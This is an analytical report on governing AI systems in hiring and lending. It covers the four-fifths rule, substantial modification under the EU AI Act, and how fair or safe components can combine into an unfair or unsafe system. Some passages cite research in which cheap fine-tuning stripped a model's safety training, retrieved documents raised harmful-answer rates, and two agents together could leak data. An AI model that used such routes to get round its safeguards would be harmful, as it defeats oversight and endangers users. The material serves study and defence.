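A random draw would select on average about 62 people from group A and 38 from group B, so the ratio of 0.91 at the cut-off would carry over to the interviews. But about one in five draws would produce a ratio below 0.80 by chance, which is why the test covers several rounds together.

Under the draw, someone who scored 95 would have no better chance of an interview than someone who scored 61, which is wasteful if the score predicts performance well. The employer could instead interview all 434 people, but at 45 minutes each this would take about 325 hours rather than 75. Interviewing the top 264 would raise the ratio only to 0.70. Reserving places for group B would fix the ratio, but it would mean choosing individuals by their group, which EU law allows only within narrow limits.

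### The four-fifths rule and the EU legal test

American federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is a screening convention that helps identify procedures that deserve a closer look. The National Law Review describes the guidelines as a framework for employers to show that a procedure with adverse impact is nonetheless job-related and consistent with business necessity.

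The ratio is also a rough measure because it ignores the number of applicants. If both groups had the same underlying chance of scoring 70, a gap of at least 9 percentage points would arise by luck in fewer than 1 in 500 hiring rounds of this size. With a tenth as many applicants, it would arise in about 1 in 3, although the ratio would still be 0.70.

The American government is now abandoning the guidelines. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* objects that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their probable intent, which pressured them to discriminate by race. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell,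 former agency leaders counter that Supreme Court decisions over many years support enforcing the disparate-impact rules, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence that only one justice signed.

The federal personnel office removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations on 31 July. NT Lakis expects the removal to have limited practical impact on private employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to finish withdrawing the guidelines in November, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and the EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Neither the opinion nor a withdrawal would repeal the statute, so private lawsuits like Mobley's can continue.

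Under the EU's equality directives, an apparently neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it. The directives set no percentage, so the four-fifths rule is not the legal test for the European employer. The European Commission's draft cites judgments that apply equality law from the stage of access to employment, so the employer can't avoid it by arguing that it hasn't hired anyone yet.

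A ratio of 0.375 could well lead a court to presume discrimination, and the employer would then have to justify interviewing people strictly in order of score. The ratio does not prove that the employer has broken the law.

### Whether the score predicts good work

The employer's best justification would be that people with higher scores do the job better. The case doesn't show whether they do, because nobody has started work yet and the figures cover only who passed and who got an interview. The figures also don't show whether the groups differ in a qualification that the job really requires.

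The draft's discussion of job advertisements separates requirements a person may be unable to do the job without from characteristics an employer merely prefers. The same distinction would be useful here. If the model gives extra points for a licence the law requires for the job, the employer has a strong argument for doing so. If it gives them for ten years without a gap in employment, the employer would have to explain why someone who took two years off to care for a child would do the job less well.

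If the vendor measured accuracy against managers' ratings, and those managers rated people from group B unfairly low, the model could predict the ratings very well and still be a poor guide to who works well. The vendor would need to compare the scores, separately for each group, with something less dependent on managers' opinions, such as workers' error rates.

The employer can't easily test the score now, because it never meets anyone ranked below 100th. The random draw would give it interview results for people who scored 60 or more. If those who scored 65 did as well as those who scored 90, the employer would have little reason to return to the sorted list. If they did much worse, it would have some evidence for sorting by score, though it would still need to check that the interviewers had not seen the scores beforehand.

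## What must be checked again when one layer changes?

The employer in the hiring example could move its cut-off from 70 to 60 because the vendor's instructions allowed any value from 55 to 75. A cut-off of 40 might have been a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment. Article 3 of the AI Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

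Whether a change is substantial determines whether the system needs a new assessment, but not which tests the engineers have to repeat. A retrained model needs new tests even if the change isn't substantial, and some old results usually remain valid after a substantial change.

### The test for a substantial modification

Article 43(4), in the 2024 wording that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the new assessment even if the current deployer keeps using the system. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the modified system counts as a new one. If a company other than the provider makes such a change, that company becomes the provider.

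Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification unless the vendor had planned for them. Whether the system has been substantially modified is less clear if the retailer only extends the original system from entry-level jobs to all its vacancies, because the purpose then grows within a single listed use.

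The word "affected" is also unclear. Article 3 covers changes that affect compliance, while the recital covers any change that "may" affect it. In the ordinary sense of the word, an update that makes a system more accurate affects compliance too. Schnurr traces the concept to the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding guide to EU product rules, which treats a change as substantial only if, among other things, the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. On that reading, an update that only improves the system wouldn't be substantial. But retraining rarely improves results for everyone, and a formula that gets better on average may get worse for farm workers.

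### Changes planned in advance

The definition leaves out changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start. Article 43(4) expressly excludes such changes for systems that continue to learn after release, if the technical documentation describes them. The definition isn't limited to those systems, so the builder of the loan system could also exclude ordinary updates by planning and assessing them at the start.

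For example, the builder could plan to retrain the scoring formula every January on the latest ten years of loan records, and to replace the old version only if the new one still refuses at least 60% of future defaulters at the 10% cut-off. "The model may be updated" would hardly count as a plan, because nobody could assess the update's effects in advance. Schnurr points out that providers have a strategic choice, since a broad initial assessment takes more work but spares them and their customers later ones.

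The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of this idea for medical devices. Since December 2022, US law has expressly allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and in December 2024 the FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI software. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, if a plan covers retraining scan-reading software for a new type of scanner, and the retrained software passes the tests in the plan, the manufacturer can release it without another submission to the FDA.

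The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas a provider of a credit-scoring system in the EU carries out its own conformity assessment and so approves its own plan. If the builder had set the limit at 30% of future defaulters instead of 60%, the authorities might not notice until they asked for the documentation.

### One change in each layer

Suppose the builder planned none of the following changes to the loan system. Whether each is substantial is a matter of interpretation.

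**Newer training data.** The builder replaces the oldest loan records with last year's and retrains the formula. The cut-off stays at 10%, but someone who used to score 11% may now score 9% and get a loan the system would have refused before. The builder has to check the new records for gaps and bias, then measure accuracy again for each group and at the cut-off. Schnurr discusses a similar case, in which a company regularly retrains a hiring model on the latest twelve months of applications and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. Routine retraining is probably not a substantial modification if the results stay within the limits the builder originally accepted.

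The builder switches to a new version of the payslip model, which reads gross pay where the old one read take-home pay. A worker who takes home €1,950 now appears to earn €2,500. The risk formula was fitted to take-home pay, so it underestimates her risk even though its weights haven't changed. The application form still asks for take-home pay, so in nearly every case the form and the payslip reading now differ by more than the 20% in rule P-8, and the case goes to an underwriter. An engineer who tested only how well the new model reads payslips might report an improvement. Fine-tuning the old model could have the same effect. A change that affects both the formula and a safeguard is likely to be substantial.

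**A new cut-off or system prompt.** In the earlier test, raising the cut-off from 10% to 15% reduced the share of future defaulters who were refused to 34%, far below the builder's minimum of 60%. It would be hard to argue that such a change doesn't affect compliance with the accuracy requirement. The scores don't need to be tested again.

A prompt change needs more checking because its effect depends on the model. The builder might try to fix the farm payslips by telling the payslip model to convert weekly pay into monthly pay. The model would then correctly turn €450 a week into €1,950 a month, but it might also treat a part-time worker's €600 a month as weekly pay and turn it into €2,600. So the builder has to repeat the farm payslip test and test ordinary monthly payslips too.

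The builder redesigns the clerk's screen and removes the warning "few similar applicants in the training data". Every score and recommendation stays the same. But suppose that, in a trial, clerks questioned 30 of 100 doubtful refusals with the warning and only 6 of 100 without it. If the builder accepted the remaining risk because clerks would see the warning, that decision no longer has a basis. The change may well be substantial, because it weakens the human oversight that Article 14 requires.

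### Retesting by dependency

The builder can work out which tests to repeat if each test in its risk file lists the components whose behaviour the result depended on. When a component changes, the builder repeats every test that lists that component or a later one that uses its output. The table applies this method to the four changes.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Records to update | Results that still hold |
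|---|---|---|---|
| Formula retrained on newer records | Data checks; accuracy by group; results at the cut-off | Data description; formula version; declared accuracy | Payslip tests; rule P-8 |
| Payslip model replaced | Payslip tests; rule P-8; decisions of the assembled system | Risk R-17; model version; instructions for use | Data checks; formula's accuracy when it receives correct take-home pay |
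| Cut-off raised to 15% | Defaulters refused; refusals by group | Reason and approver; declared accuracy; explanations for applicants | Accuracy of the scores; payslip tests |
| Warning removed | Trial with clerks; rate of overrides | Image of the screen; instructions for use; remaining-risk decision | Data checks; accuracy of the scores; results at the cut-off |

European product law supports this approach. As Schnurr explains, the Blue Guide requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests or write new documents on aspects the modification doesn't affect. The manufacturer still has to show that those aspects are unaffected, which is difficult without a record of the dependencies.

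The list of dependencies may have to include other companies' systems. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates the risk of an operation. Its rating feeds into System B, which advises on anaesthetic doses, and System C, which monitors patients on the ward. C uses looser alarm limits for patients whom A rates as low-risk, to spare staff false alarms, and passes its own results to System D, which helps allocate beds.

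The vendor of A then recalibrates it on data from newer patients, following a plan declared in advance, and A becomes more accurate for elderly people. B and C now receive ratings that mean something different from the ones their vendors tested. If A moves a patient from high risk to low, C waits longer before raising an alarm, although nobody has changed C. A's update is probably not a substantial modification. The vendor's plan would need to list B and C as systems that depend on A, but the vendor may not know that the hospital has connected them.

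### The one-third guideline for general-purpose models

A company that changes a general-purpose model may become the provider of a new model, with documentation duties of its own. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for model providers say this happens when the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, a change meets this test if it uses more than one third of the original model's training compute (the number of calculations used to train it).

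A common estimate of training compute is six calculations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴.

One third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the bank fine-tunes all the parameters on 100 million tokens of customer conversations, it uses

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹,

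which is 50,000 times below the threshold. The bank would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it. Where a company cannot find out the original figure, the guidelines substitute one third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for other models. Even the lower of these is about 800 times what the bank used.

Cheap fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues largely undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. AlienChat's developers used no training compute when they rewrote their system prompts.

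Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models instead. This is closer to what matters legally, and it can reveal changes that average scores hide. Suppose both models answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, but the modified model gets 150 wrong that the original got right and 150 right that the original got wrong. Their averages are identical, but their behaviour differs on 300 questions. The result still depends on which questions are asked. A bank that asked only about mortgages wouldn't discover that its model had started helping with fraud.

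Hacker and Holweg sort modifications by type, so an engineer can know the answer before training starts, without running tests. But their types overlap, as prompts used for jailbreaking showed.

The compute guideline is defensible as a rule about who has to document a model, because a company can calculate the answer in advance and most small changes stay below the threshold. But it doesn't help decide what to test again. The same fine-tuning run could use 1/50,000 of the compute that would make the bank a model provider and still be a substantial modification of a high-risk system that uses the model.

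### Proposals for the missing guidelines

*Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no date for them. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned to develop them during 2026. They do not appear to have been published by early December. Latvia's central bank lists four sets of finished guidelines in *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, none of which covers substantial modification.

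Schnurr wrote his paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, to influence these guidelines. The series received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient rule, though CERRE states that they are not responsible for the contents. Schnurr wants the Commission to treat new functions that add risk, and significant changes in performance, bias or robustness, as signs of a substantial modification. He also suggests lists of changes that do and don't qualify, like those in the EU's guidance on medical device software.

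His typology separates changes to the model, the wider system, the safeguards and the organisation. It splits the policy layer, putting system prompts under the wider system and filters under safeguards. Changes to human oversight come under organisation, but changes to a clerk's screen have no obvious place.

Schnurr would generally leave routine updates outside the regime, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. To prevent abuse, he suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial one. Suppose the loan system refuses 66% of future defaulters when the builder first assesses it, and each yearly update is allowed to do up to 2 percentage points worse than the previous version. If every update loses 1.5 points, all of them pass, but after five years the system refuses only 58.5% of future defaulters, which is below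 the original limit of 60%. Comparing each update with the version the builder first assessed would catch this decline with almost no extra work, and it seems worth requiring even without a periodic check.

Schnurr's other proposals concern the boundary between testing and release, cooperation between companies, consistency with other EU laws, and general-purpose systems, which have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. One of those laws, the Cyber Resilience Act, has a definition of substantial modification with the same structure. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced final guidance on that law in July 2026, with 67 practical examples. The guidance covers only cybersecurity, so it can show providers how to compare an update with an earlier risk assessment but not how much bias to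 tolerate.

### Updates that nobody announces

All of this assumes that the company responsible for testing knows about the change. Schnurr finds few rules in the Act on who must tell whom. A company that modifies someone else's system doesn't appear to have a direct duty to notify the original provider. Schnurr also leaves open what suppliers must tell the companies that use their products.

If the model supplier replaces the payslip model without changing its name or version number, the builder's test results describe a model that is no longer running. Read literally, Article 25 could make the supplier the provider of a loan system it doesn't know about. An authority would more likely hold the builder responsible, because the builder chose to rely on a model that could change without warning.

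Suppliers also test new versions by sending them a random share of live requests, so two applicants with identical payslips could get different readings on the same afternoon. Schnurr notes that it is unclear whether such a trial counts as research, which the Act largely exempts, or as use of a modified system. The builder can log which version handled each request only if the supplier provides that information.

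The builder can ask in its contract for a fixed version and for notice before the supplier withdraws it. It can also compare the answers in its weekly payslip check one by one, because the total number of errors might stay the same when the model changes. The old and new models might each misread 60 of 400 payslips, but probably not the same 60.

The bank depends on the builder in the same way. Under Article 27, it has to update its fundamental rights impact assessment when the facts in that assessment change. It can't do so if the builder changes the screen or the formula without telling the bank. The bank could submit the same few dozen invented applications to a test copy of the system after every update and once a month in between, and ask the builder to explain any decision that changes.

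## Can every layer pass while the whole system fails?

The bank uses invented applications to test the loan system from the form to the decision, whereas most tests in the builder's risk file examine one part. The two kinds of test can disagree, because every layer may meet its own requirement while the assembled system treats people unfairly or harms them. If that happens often, a layer-by-layer method could falsely reassure the people who rely on it.

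### Fair parts in an unfair combination

Safety engineers had studied this problem for decades before fairness researchers did. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) began the fairness work from the principle that people who are similar for the purposes of a task should have similar chances of a good outcome. It proves that for any two tasks, trivial cases aside, there are programs that are each fair alone but produce unfair results when they compete for the same people.

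Suppose the bank's app has room for one offer on its home screen. An insurance program picks 80% of customers with small children and 20% of the others, which is fair because parents have more use for family insurance. A loan program picks 50% of creditworthy customers, with or without children. If both programs pick the same customer, the app shows the insurance offer. A customer therefore sees the loan offer with probability (1 − p) × p′, where p is her chance of being picked for insurance and p′ is her chance of being picked for a loan.

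| Creditworthy customer | Picked for insurance | Picked for a loan | Sees the loan offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With small children | 80% | 50% | 20% × 50% = 10% |
| Without small children | 20% | 50% | 80% × 50% = 40% |

The loan program treats the two customers identically, so a test of that program alone would find nothing wrong. The proof covers every possible rule for choosing between the programs when both pick the same person. Dwork and Ilvento propose instead that the app first choose a program at random and then run only that one. If each program is equally likely to be chosen, both customers see the loan offer 25% of the time. However, the share of these parents who see any offer falls from 90% to 65%.

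Correcting the figures for a large group may not help a smaller group within it. In another of their examples, sellers of household goods outbid a job advertiser for the attention of new mothers, so too few women see the job advertisements. The advertiser then bids more for women in general and soon reaches equal shares of men and women, but most of the women it reaches are not mothers. It may not be allowed to collect the data on parenthood that would reveal this.

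Tests of the whole system can mislead too. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance of a loan at any one bank, while half of group A has a 100% chance and the other half 50%. Both groups average 75%. If everyone applies to two such banks, 93.75% of group B but only 87.5% of group A get at least one loan. The group averages have moved apart, even though any two people's chances are now closer together or still equal. Dwork and Ilvento also showed that parts that look unfair can combine into a fair system, so a failed component test doesn't prove the system is unfair.

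Later work has mostly extended the problem rather than solved it. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) describes a banking pipeline in which one AI component scores customers for money-laundering risk and another uses that score to set their credit lines. A score that is reasonable for choosing which accounts to watch may be a poor reason to lend someone less. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that small disadvantages can compound when several systems judge the same people. If applicants have to pass five checks, and each check passes one group at 90% of the other group's rate, every check satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the first group's overall pass rate is only 59% of the other's. A 2026 survey, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, concludes that analysts have to examine bias in the whole system,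 including its people and procedures.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a similar proof for safety. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden result separately may reach it together if the result requires abilities from both. For example, one of the bank's agents might be able to read account data and another to send email, so together they could leak the data. Checking each agent separately therefore doesn't guarantee that the pair is safe, though the proof doesn't show how often such pairs cause trouble. The bank could also prevent this leak with a rule about the connection between the agents, limiting what they may pass to each other.

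### Safety and its setting

Safety engineers had reached a similar conclusion much earlier by studying accidents. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how a system's parts interact. She distinguishes it from reliability with the example of a gun. The gun works equally reliably in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but firing it is safe only in the desert, and no test of the gun alone would reveal that difference.

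Leveson lists three assumptions behind the usual practice of studying a system in parts: separating the parts does not distort the property being studied, their interactions are known and fairly simple, and findings about the parts add up to findings about the whole. The loan system's cut-off fits these assumptions quite well, because anyone with the scores can calculate what a new cut-off would do. The clerk's screen fits them badly, because how clerks respond to a score depends on their workload, what else they can see and whether their manager rewards speed.

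Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when evidence about a part comes from another setting. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the new airliner. The subsystem worked differently in the airliner in important ways, and pilots did not know. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year. A supplier that offers the payslip model's record at one bank as proof that it will work at another makes the same kind of argument. Kroll and colleagues consider tests of a model's accuracy, bias and robustness necessary but not sufficient to establish safety.

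In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe an "abstraction error" that engineers make when they treat fairness as a property of software. They argue that it is a property of the social and legal systems the software is used in, such as employment or criminal justice. They identify five traps, which the examples in the table apply to the loan system.

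| Trap | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of what produces the outcome | Testing the recommendation but not what clerks do with it |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a different social setting | Selling a formula for salaried workers to a rural lender |
| Formalism | Reducing fairness to mathematics | Taking a ratio of 0.80 as proof of fair lending |
| Ripple effect | Overlooking how the tool changes the people around it | Underwriters get out of practice at judging files |
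| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer must be technical | Refining the score when applicants mainly need someone to read their file |

Their example of the framing trap is a tool that advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial. Its developer might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below a set level if the court uses the recommended thresholds. That guarantee may no longer hold if a judge follows the advice only sometimes, and it may be worthless if she departs from it more often for one group. The recruiters' sorted list undid a fair cut-off in much the same way.

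The four layers offer some protection against the framing trap, because an analyst describing the interface layer has to ask what the clerk sees. They offer little against the ripple effect, because no layer includes the underwriters' fading skills, and none against solutionism, because no layer includes the option of not using AI. An analyst who fills in all four rows and considers the description complete has still fallen into the framing trap.

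### Credit components that pass their own checks

Researchers at the Santander bank's AI lab applied this argument to lending. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated 200 credit components that assess two equally creditworthy groups. People in one group have "thin files", meaning few credit records, so estimates of their creditworthiness are less certain: the uncertainty is 0.65, against 0.30 for the other group. Their formal argument uses components that deduct a margin for uncertainty:

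cautious score = estimate − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets how cautious the component is. Suppose λ is 0.3 and the component approves anyone who scores at least 0.45. Two applicants both have an estimate of 0.60. The one with an ordinary file scores 0.51 and gets the loan, while the one with a thin file scores about 0.41 and doesn't. The component's own check asks only whether people with the same cautious score get the same decision. They always do, so the component always passes.

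In the simulation, all 200 components respond to a shared signal about loan losses by becoming more cautious. Over 400 steps, the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 percentage points, the limit the researchers had set, to 41, and no check failed. The researchers then added a monitor that tracked the gap across all components, restricted some of them whenever the gap exceeded the limit, and applied a correction. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

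De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated the applicants, components and losses, and they warn that the size of the effect will not carry over to real lending. Their monitor also had direct access to the gap, whereas a bank would often lack reliable data on who belongs to which group. A second simulation compared two ways of detecting a change in behaviour. Monitoring the whole pattern of decisions gave a median of 65 steps' warning before a violation, compared with 12 for counting prohibited actions. But the researchers had designed the change so that harmless decisions shifted first, which favours monitoring the whole pattern.

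The paper argues for most of its recommendations without testing them. It proposes a governance architecture called ARIA, which includes limits on each agent's authority, monitoring across agents, and exercises to keep staff competent to judge cases themselves. A five-stage programme to test ARIA is still only a plan.

The main result also depends on a weak check. Each component deducts more from applicants with thin files, so comparing approval rates by group within a single component would probably have exposed the problem. The simulation is good evidence that a badly chosen local test can miss discrimination. Dwork and Ilvento's result is better evidence that fair components can combine into an unfair system, because each of their programs is fair for its own task.

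### Adding up the risk of the parts

The gap in the cautious scores is λ × (0.65 − 0.30), the caution setting multiplied by the difference in data quality. The gap disappears if the records are equally good or if the caution setting is zero, so any division of it between the data and the setting would be arbitrary.

This matters for any method that gives each part its own share of the risk. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a program that monitors an AI system in use and estimates the risk from its datasets, hardware and models. They define risk, R, as expected harm: the harm of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. They then write

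R ≈ R(datasets) + R(hardware) + R(models)

and give each term a budget. The monitor sees only what enters and leaves the system. It predicts the next interaction, and when the system does something unexpected, it estimates which component is the likely source. It can then restrict the use of that component.

In Banerjee and Raju's method, the three terms absorb interactions between the parts, depending on how users rate and calibrate the components. Banerjee and Raju do not claim that the parts are causally independent, or that behaviour alone can reveal each part's effect. They accept that a fuller version could add terms for human oversight, the setting and interactions.

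The farm payslips show what a pure sum can misplace. The system wrongly refuses a worker only when two faults coincide: the model misreads her weekly pay, and an unclear form leads her to type in the same figure. If only one fault occurs, rule P-8 catches the mismatch. Let m be 1 if the model has its fault and 0 if not, and let f do the same for the form. Then

R = a × m + b × f + c × m × f.

Both a and b are zero, because neither fault does harm without the other. If together they cause 75 wrongful refusals a year, and each costs the applicant €2,000, then the entire risk is the interaction term c, which is €150,000 a year.

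A sum without c must assign the €150,000 to the model, the form or both. Suppose each has a budget of €100,000. An equal split assigns €75,000 to each, so both are within budget, but assigning the full amount to the model puts it over budget, even though the system and the harm are the same. CENTRY has no term for a form, but the same problem arises with any two components, including a dataset and a model.

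Such a sum can still help a company set budgets and notice that risk is rising. But a component's share is partly an accounting decision, so the builder shouldn't use that figure to justify retraining a model when rewording one line of a form might be enough.

### Judging the whole and repairing the parts

The objection defeats any claim that a system is safe because its four layers have passed. It is a much weaker objection to using layers to find causes and owners while judging the result by evidence about the whole system. Leveson says that systems theory should add to the study of parts, not replace it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly offers its five layers as a way to organise monitoring, but accepts that many failures span several of them.

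The AI Act also requires the provider to assess the system as a whole. Without the layers, though, a builder would learn from a failed end-to-end test that something was wrong but not where.

*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) reports an audit of a real recruitment tool. It maps how information would move through the tool and through the hiring process of a municipality that was considering it. The vendor's tests had found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity in the most used scoring models, which score each answer separately. But the tool sometimes passed interviews to human scorers, who read the whole conversation and could pick up more clues to a candidate's background. Recruiters could not see which scores came from people. They also couldn't edit a score, so accepting the ranking was easier than challenging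 it.

The audit compared three ways of using the tool. If it were a first filter, it would affect who went forward, but the municipality would then discard its scores. If it were used alongside video interviews, it could sway recruiters who had no rule for weighing the two. If it replaced the interviews, any bias could carry through to the final choice. The vendor's test result would be the same in all three cases. The map shows only where bias could arise, because the municipality had not yet started using the tool. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm.

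Evidence about outcomes has to come from the system's use over a long enough period. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, includes a formula for cases in which periods with little bias combine into a longer period with a lot of it. The following figures apply the formula to 200 loan applications.

| Period | Group A approved | Group B approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
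| January | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 8.9 points |
| February | 89 of 90 (98.9%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 8.9 points |
| Both months | 90 of 100 (90%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 80 points |

A bank that allowed a difference of 10 points would pass both monthly checks. Most of group A applied in the month when the bank lent more freely, and most of group B applied in the month when it was stricter. Whether this is unfair depends on why the bank's lending changed, but someone who saw only the monthly reports would have no reason to ask.

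### Changing one layer at a time

Once an end-to-end test has failed, the builder can look for the cause by changing one layer and holding the others fixed. Suppose refusals of farm workers' applications rise after an update that changed all four layers. The builder runs the same stored applications through the old system with only the new data, then with only the new model, and so on. It also runs them through the new system with one old layer restored at a time. If adding only the new model reproduces the rise and restoring only the old one removes it, the model is very probably the cause. If no single change reproduces the rise, the builder has to try combinations, of which there are 16 in total with two versions of each of the four layers.

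In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) applied this approach to language models that answer with the help of retrieved documents. They put 346 harmful questions to five fairly small open models and changed only the documents. The models answered with no documents and with three kinds of Wikipedia documents: a set that contained the answer, a set on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless articles. The table shows how often three of the models gave the correct answer to a harmful question.

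| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Documents containing the answer made every model more dangerous, while random documents made them less dangerous, which suggests that longer input alone isn't the cause. The earlier *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) concluded that the safest model without retrieval would probably be the safest with it. That held for Phi, but Qwen fell from third safest without documents to least safe of the five when the documents contained the answer.

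The figures also show a limit on using such a test to assign blame. Starting from Phi with no documents, switching to Qwen adds 5.5 percentage points and supplying the answer adds 30.6. Doing both adds 72.5, which is 36.4 more than the two separate effects combined. This extra gain, about half of the total increase, can't be attributed to either the data layer or the model layer alone. An analyst could divide it equally between them, but the experiment provides no basis for that.

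*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that a compliance assistant with an accuracy of 87.4% loses 12 to 25 points when any one of four parts is removed. These losses can't be added up to show how much each part contributes, because each loss includes the benefit of that part working with the other three.

Sometimes the builder cannot hold a layer fixed. Clerks who see a new score may start reading files differently, and a new cut-off changes which borrowers will appear in next year's training data. Replaying old applications misses both effects. *humancompatible.interconnect* (2025) is a toolkit for testing connected AI systems over repeated use, including how people's responses feed into retraining, but its results depend on how closely the simulated people behave like real ones. There is also no separate cut-off to swap if a single network has learned to output "lend" or "refuse" directly.

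In other cases every layer does what its owner intended, and the test can only show which changes would help. The bank could make its app's loan offers fairer by changing the insurance program, the loan program or the rule that chooses between them, even though none of the three is defective. Similarly, *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reduces bias in a system's answers by adjusting only the part that ranks the retrieved documents, though the bias may have begun elsewhere.

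For the farm workers, correcting either the model or the form would prevent the 75 refusals. Rewording the form is cheaper, but it leaves the model's error in place, so the builder should record both faults under R-17.

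## What other divisions have been proposed, and has any been tested?

Changing one layer at a time helps only if the analyst has divided the system usefully, and other researchers have divided it differently. Some of their schemes include things the four layers leave out, such as complaints from the people affected.

### Decision model, data and interface

Tomić and Štimac think the AI Act's definition of an AI system determines which products regulators may oversee but not what they should examine. They compare the problem to defining an octopus. A definition based on colour or shape soon fails because these change, but an octopus always has one head, three hearts and eight limbs. In their view, AI products also change, but every AI system has a decision model, data and an interface. They list three issues for each component.

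| Component | Issues for regulators |
|---|---|
| Decision model | Whether the statistical model suits its task; whether decision rules meet ethical standards and leave room for human judgement; quality and bias of training data |
| Data | Privacy and consent in training data; privacy and security of data in use; transfers between countries and lock-in to one supplier |
| Interface | Honest design that doesn't manipulate users; accessibility; protection of children, the elderly and other vulnerable people |

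Tomić and Štimac define the decision model so broadly because they start from decision theory, in which a forecast is only one input to a choice. They group the loan formula, the cut-off and the clerk's judgement together because all three shape the choice. They also include the training data because the data and the model's specification together determine what the model learns.

This works well for identifying what produces a decision, but less well for finding out who owes a duty. In the loan chain, the decision model would contain the model supplier's training data, the builder's formula, the bank's cut-off and the discretion of the bank's clerks, and no single company controls all of these.

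The three components may last longer than the four layers, partly because they make fewer distinctions. For example, a network that outputs "lend" or "refuse" directly has no cut-off to put in the policy layer, but it still counts as a decision model.

Tomić and Štimac see the late addition of general-purpose models to the Act as a sign that product-based rules go out of date. That is a fair criticism of the Act, but it doesn't show that their own components will last. They accept that someone might want to add infrastructure as another component.

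They developed the framework from their own experience, more than twenty position papers, policy briefs and media reports, and five interviews in 2023 and 2024. One interviewee was a corporate lawyer, and another was an IT expert who had helped prepare the Act for an international organisation. They then compared the Act with their nine issues. Nobody used the framework to assess a real system.

### Checking the reported gaps

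Tomić and Štimac found gaps in the Act on all nine issues, but they overstate some of them. They report that the Act has no binding accessibility standards, for example for people with disabilities. Yet Article 16(l), which has been in the Act since 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to meet the accessibility requirements of two EU directives. One covers public bodies' websites and apps, and the other covers various products and services, including consumer banking. Neither directive requires an interface in several languages, so their criticism on that point is still valid.

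The table checks six other gaps against the current Act. The assessments are interpretations.

| Reported gap | Current law | Does the gap remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is often optional for lower-risk systems | Article 50 applies whatever the risk class | Mostly not, for chatbots and synthetic content |
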